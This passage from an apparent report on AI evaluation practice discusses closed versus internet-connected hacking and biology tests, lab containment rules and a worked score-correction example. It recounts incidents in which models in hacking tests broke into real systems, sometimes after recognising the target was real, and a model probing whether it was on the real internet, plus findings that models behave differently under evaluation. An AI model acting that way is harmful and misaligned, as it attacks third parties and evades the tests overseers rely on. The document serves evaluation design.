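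The unsolved tasks support this. A model that fails an ExploitGym task scores zero on it, yet models stuck on such tasks broke into a well-known company. Anyone who had seen only the scores would have underestimated the models. A shorter run might have ended before the break-in, and a model that refused hacking requests might not have attempted the tasks at all.

The models also shared discoveries and divided up the work, which let them pool computing power from separate runs. To learn safely what such a group can do, testers would have to deliberately let agents cooperate in a closed environment and score the group.

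Still, an accident revealed these abilities, and the score did not reflect them. The incident is a good reason to design harder and more varied tests, but not a good reason to give a model with few safeguards a way to reach other people's systems. The institute's simulated attacks had already given similar evidence without harming anyone.

Anthropic's incidents support this argument much less. In the three that the company described in July, Claude used basic techniques, such as trying weak passwords, and found no complex flaws. The surprise was that it went ahead, sometimes after recognising that the target was real. This is more a matter of how the model behaves than how skilled it is, and stronger elicitation of hacking skill might not have predicted it. Anthropic's pre-release checks of behaviour had not shown misalignment this severe.

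### What a closed test can miss

Closed tests lose more realism in some subjects than in others. When OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss, a web browser accounted for much of the gain in biology but hardly helped with hacking. Cutting off the internet may therefore weaken biology tests most, although the serious incidents happened in hacking tests. Anthropic's experts mostly had web search when they tested Mythos 5.1 for help with weapons. Testers could replace web search with a large saved collection of web pages, which a model can search but not act on. They would lose recent material and anything they had not thought to save.

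To test a model's hacking ability, testers can run real software on an isolated machine. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra after tightening its controls, so isolated tests can evidently still reveal very strong abilities. However, these tests are worse at reproducing a live network, with its forgotten machines, careless users and defenders who respond. A model that fails in a simulation might therefore still succeed on a real network.

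Some of the new precautions also affect which abilities a test can reveal. Anthropic now wants testers to confirm that each hacking challenge has a solution, because models that cannot finish a task tend to look elsewhere for a solution. This would remove an important cause of the Hugging Face incident. But the most informative task for a very strong model may be one that nobody has solved, such as finding a new flaw in well-protected software. Testers could keep a few such tasks and not deduct points if the model stops and reports that it is stuck.

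As simulations become more convincing, it will be harder for a model to notice that a test has gone wrong. Anthropic's internal research model spent a long time checking whether it was on the real internet and decided that it was on a complete replica. Anthropic therefore asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of telling the model that it has no access, so that the instruction still applies if someone has left a connection open.

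A closed test can also make a model look less safe than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that six models did worse on safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for changed the results substantially. The study measured the agents' safety, not their capability, so it cannot show how much ability a closed test hides.

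A company could estimate that loss by running a small sample of tasks with and without internet access, allowing live access only under close monitoring. Suppose the model in the invented hacking case solves 9 of 20 sample tasks in a closed environment and 12 with internet access. If the same ratio held for the full set, a score of 43 in the closed environment would correspond to about 57 with access, which is above the alarm level of 50. A sample of 20 is too small to give a precise correction, so the company should treat the result as a reason for a wider safety buffer.

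### New rules for containment only

OpenAI's current elicitation commitments date from April 2025. Its publications on testing practice since the incident cover isolation, monitoring and the models' behaviour. OpenAI has not said what happens when isolation rules out a tool that the best available scaffold would use.

Anthropic has not restored the elicitation clause it deleted in February. Its August rules for hacking tests, which it follows and asks outside testers to adopt, are much more specific than anything its Responsible Scaling Policy says about how hard to test. In November it also published *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), but this general advice deals with a model's tendency to cause harm "rather than measuring specific capabilities".

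Under Anthropic's August rules, a hacking test of an unreleased model may use the internet only if testers can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its permitted scope. This sensibly puts containment ahead of measuring the model's full ability, but neither company has promised to report how much a closed environment lowered a model's score.
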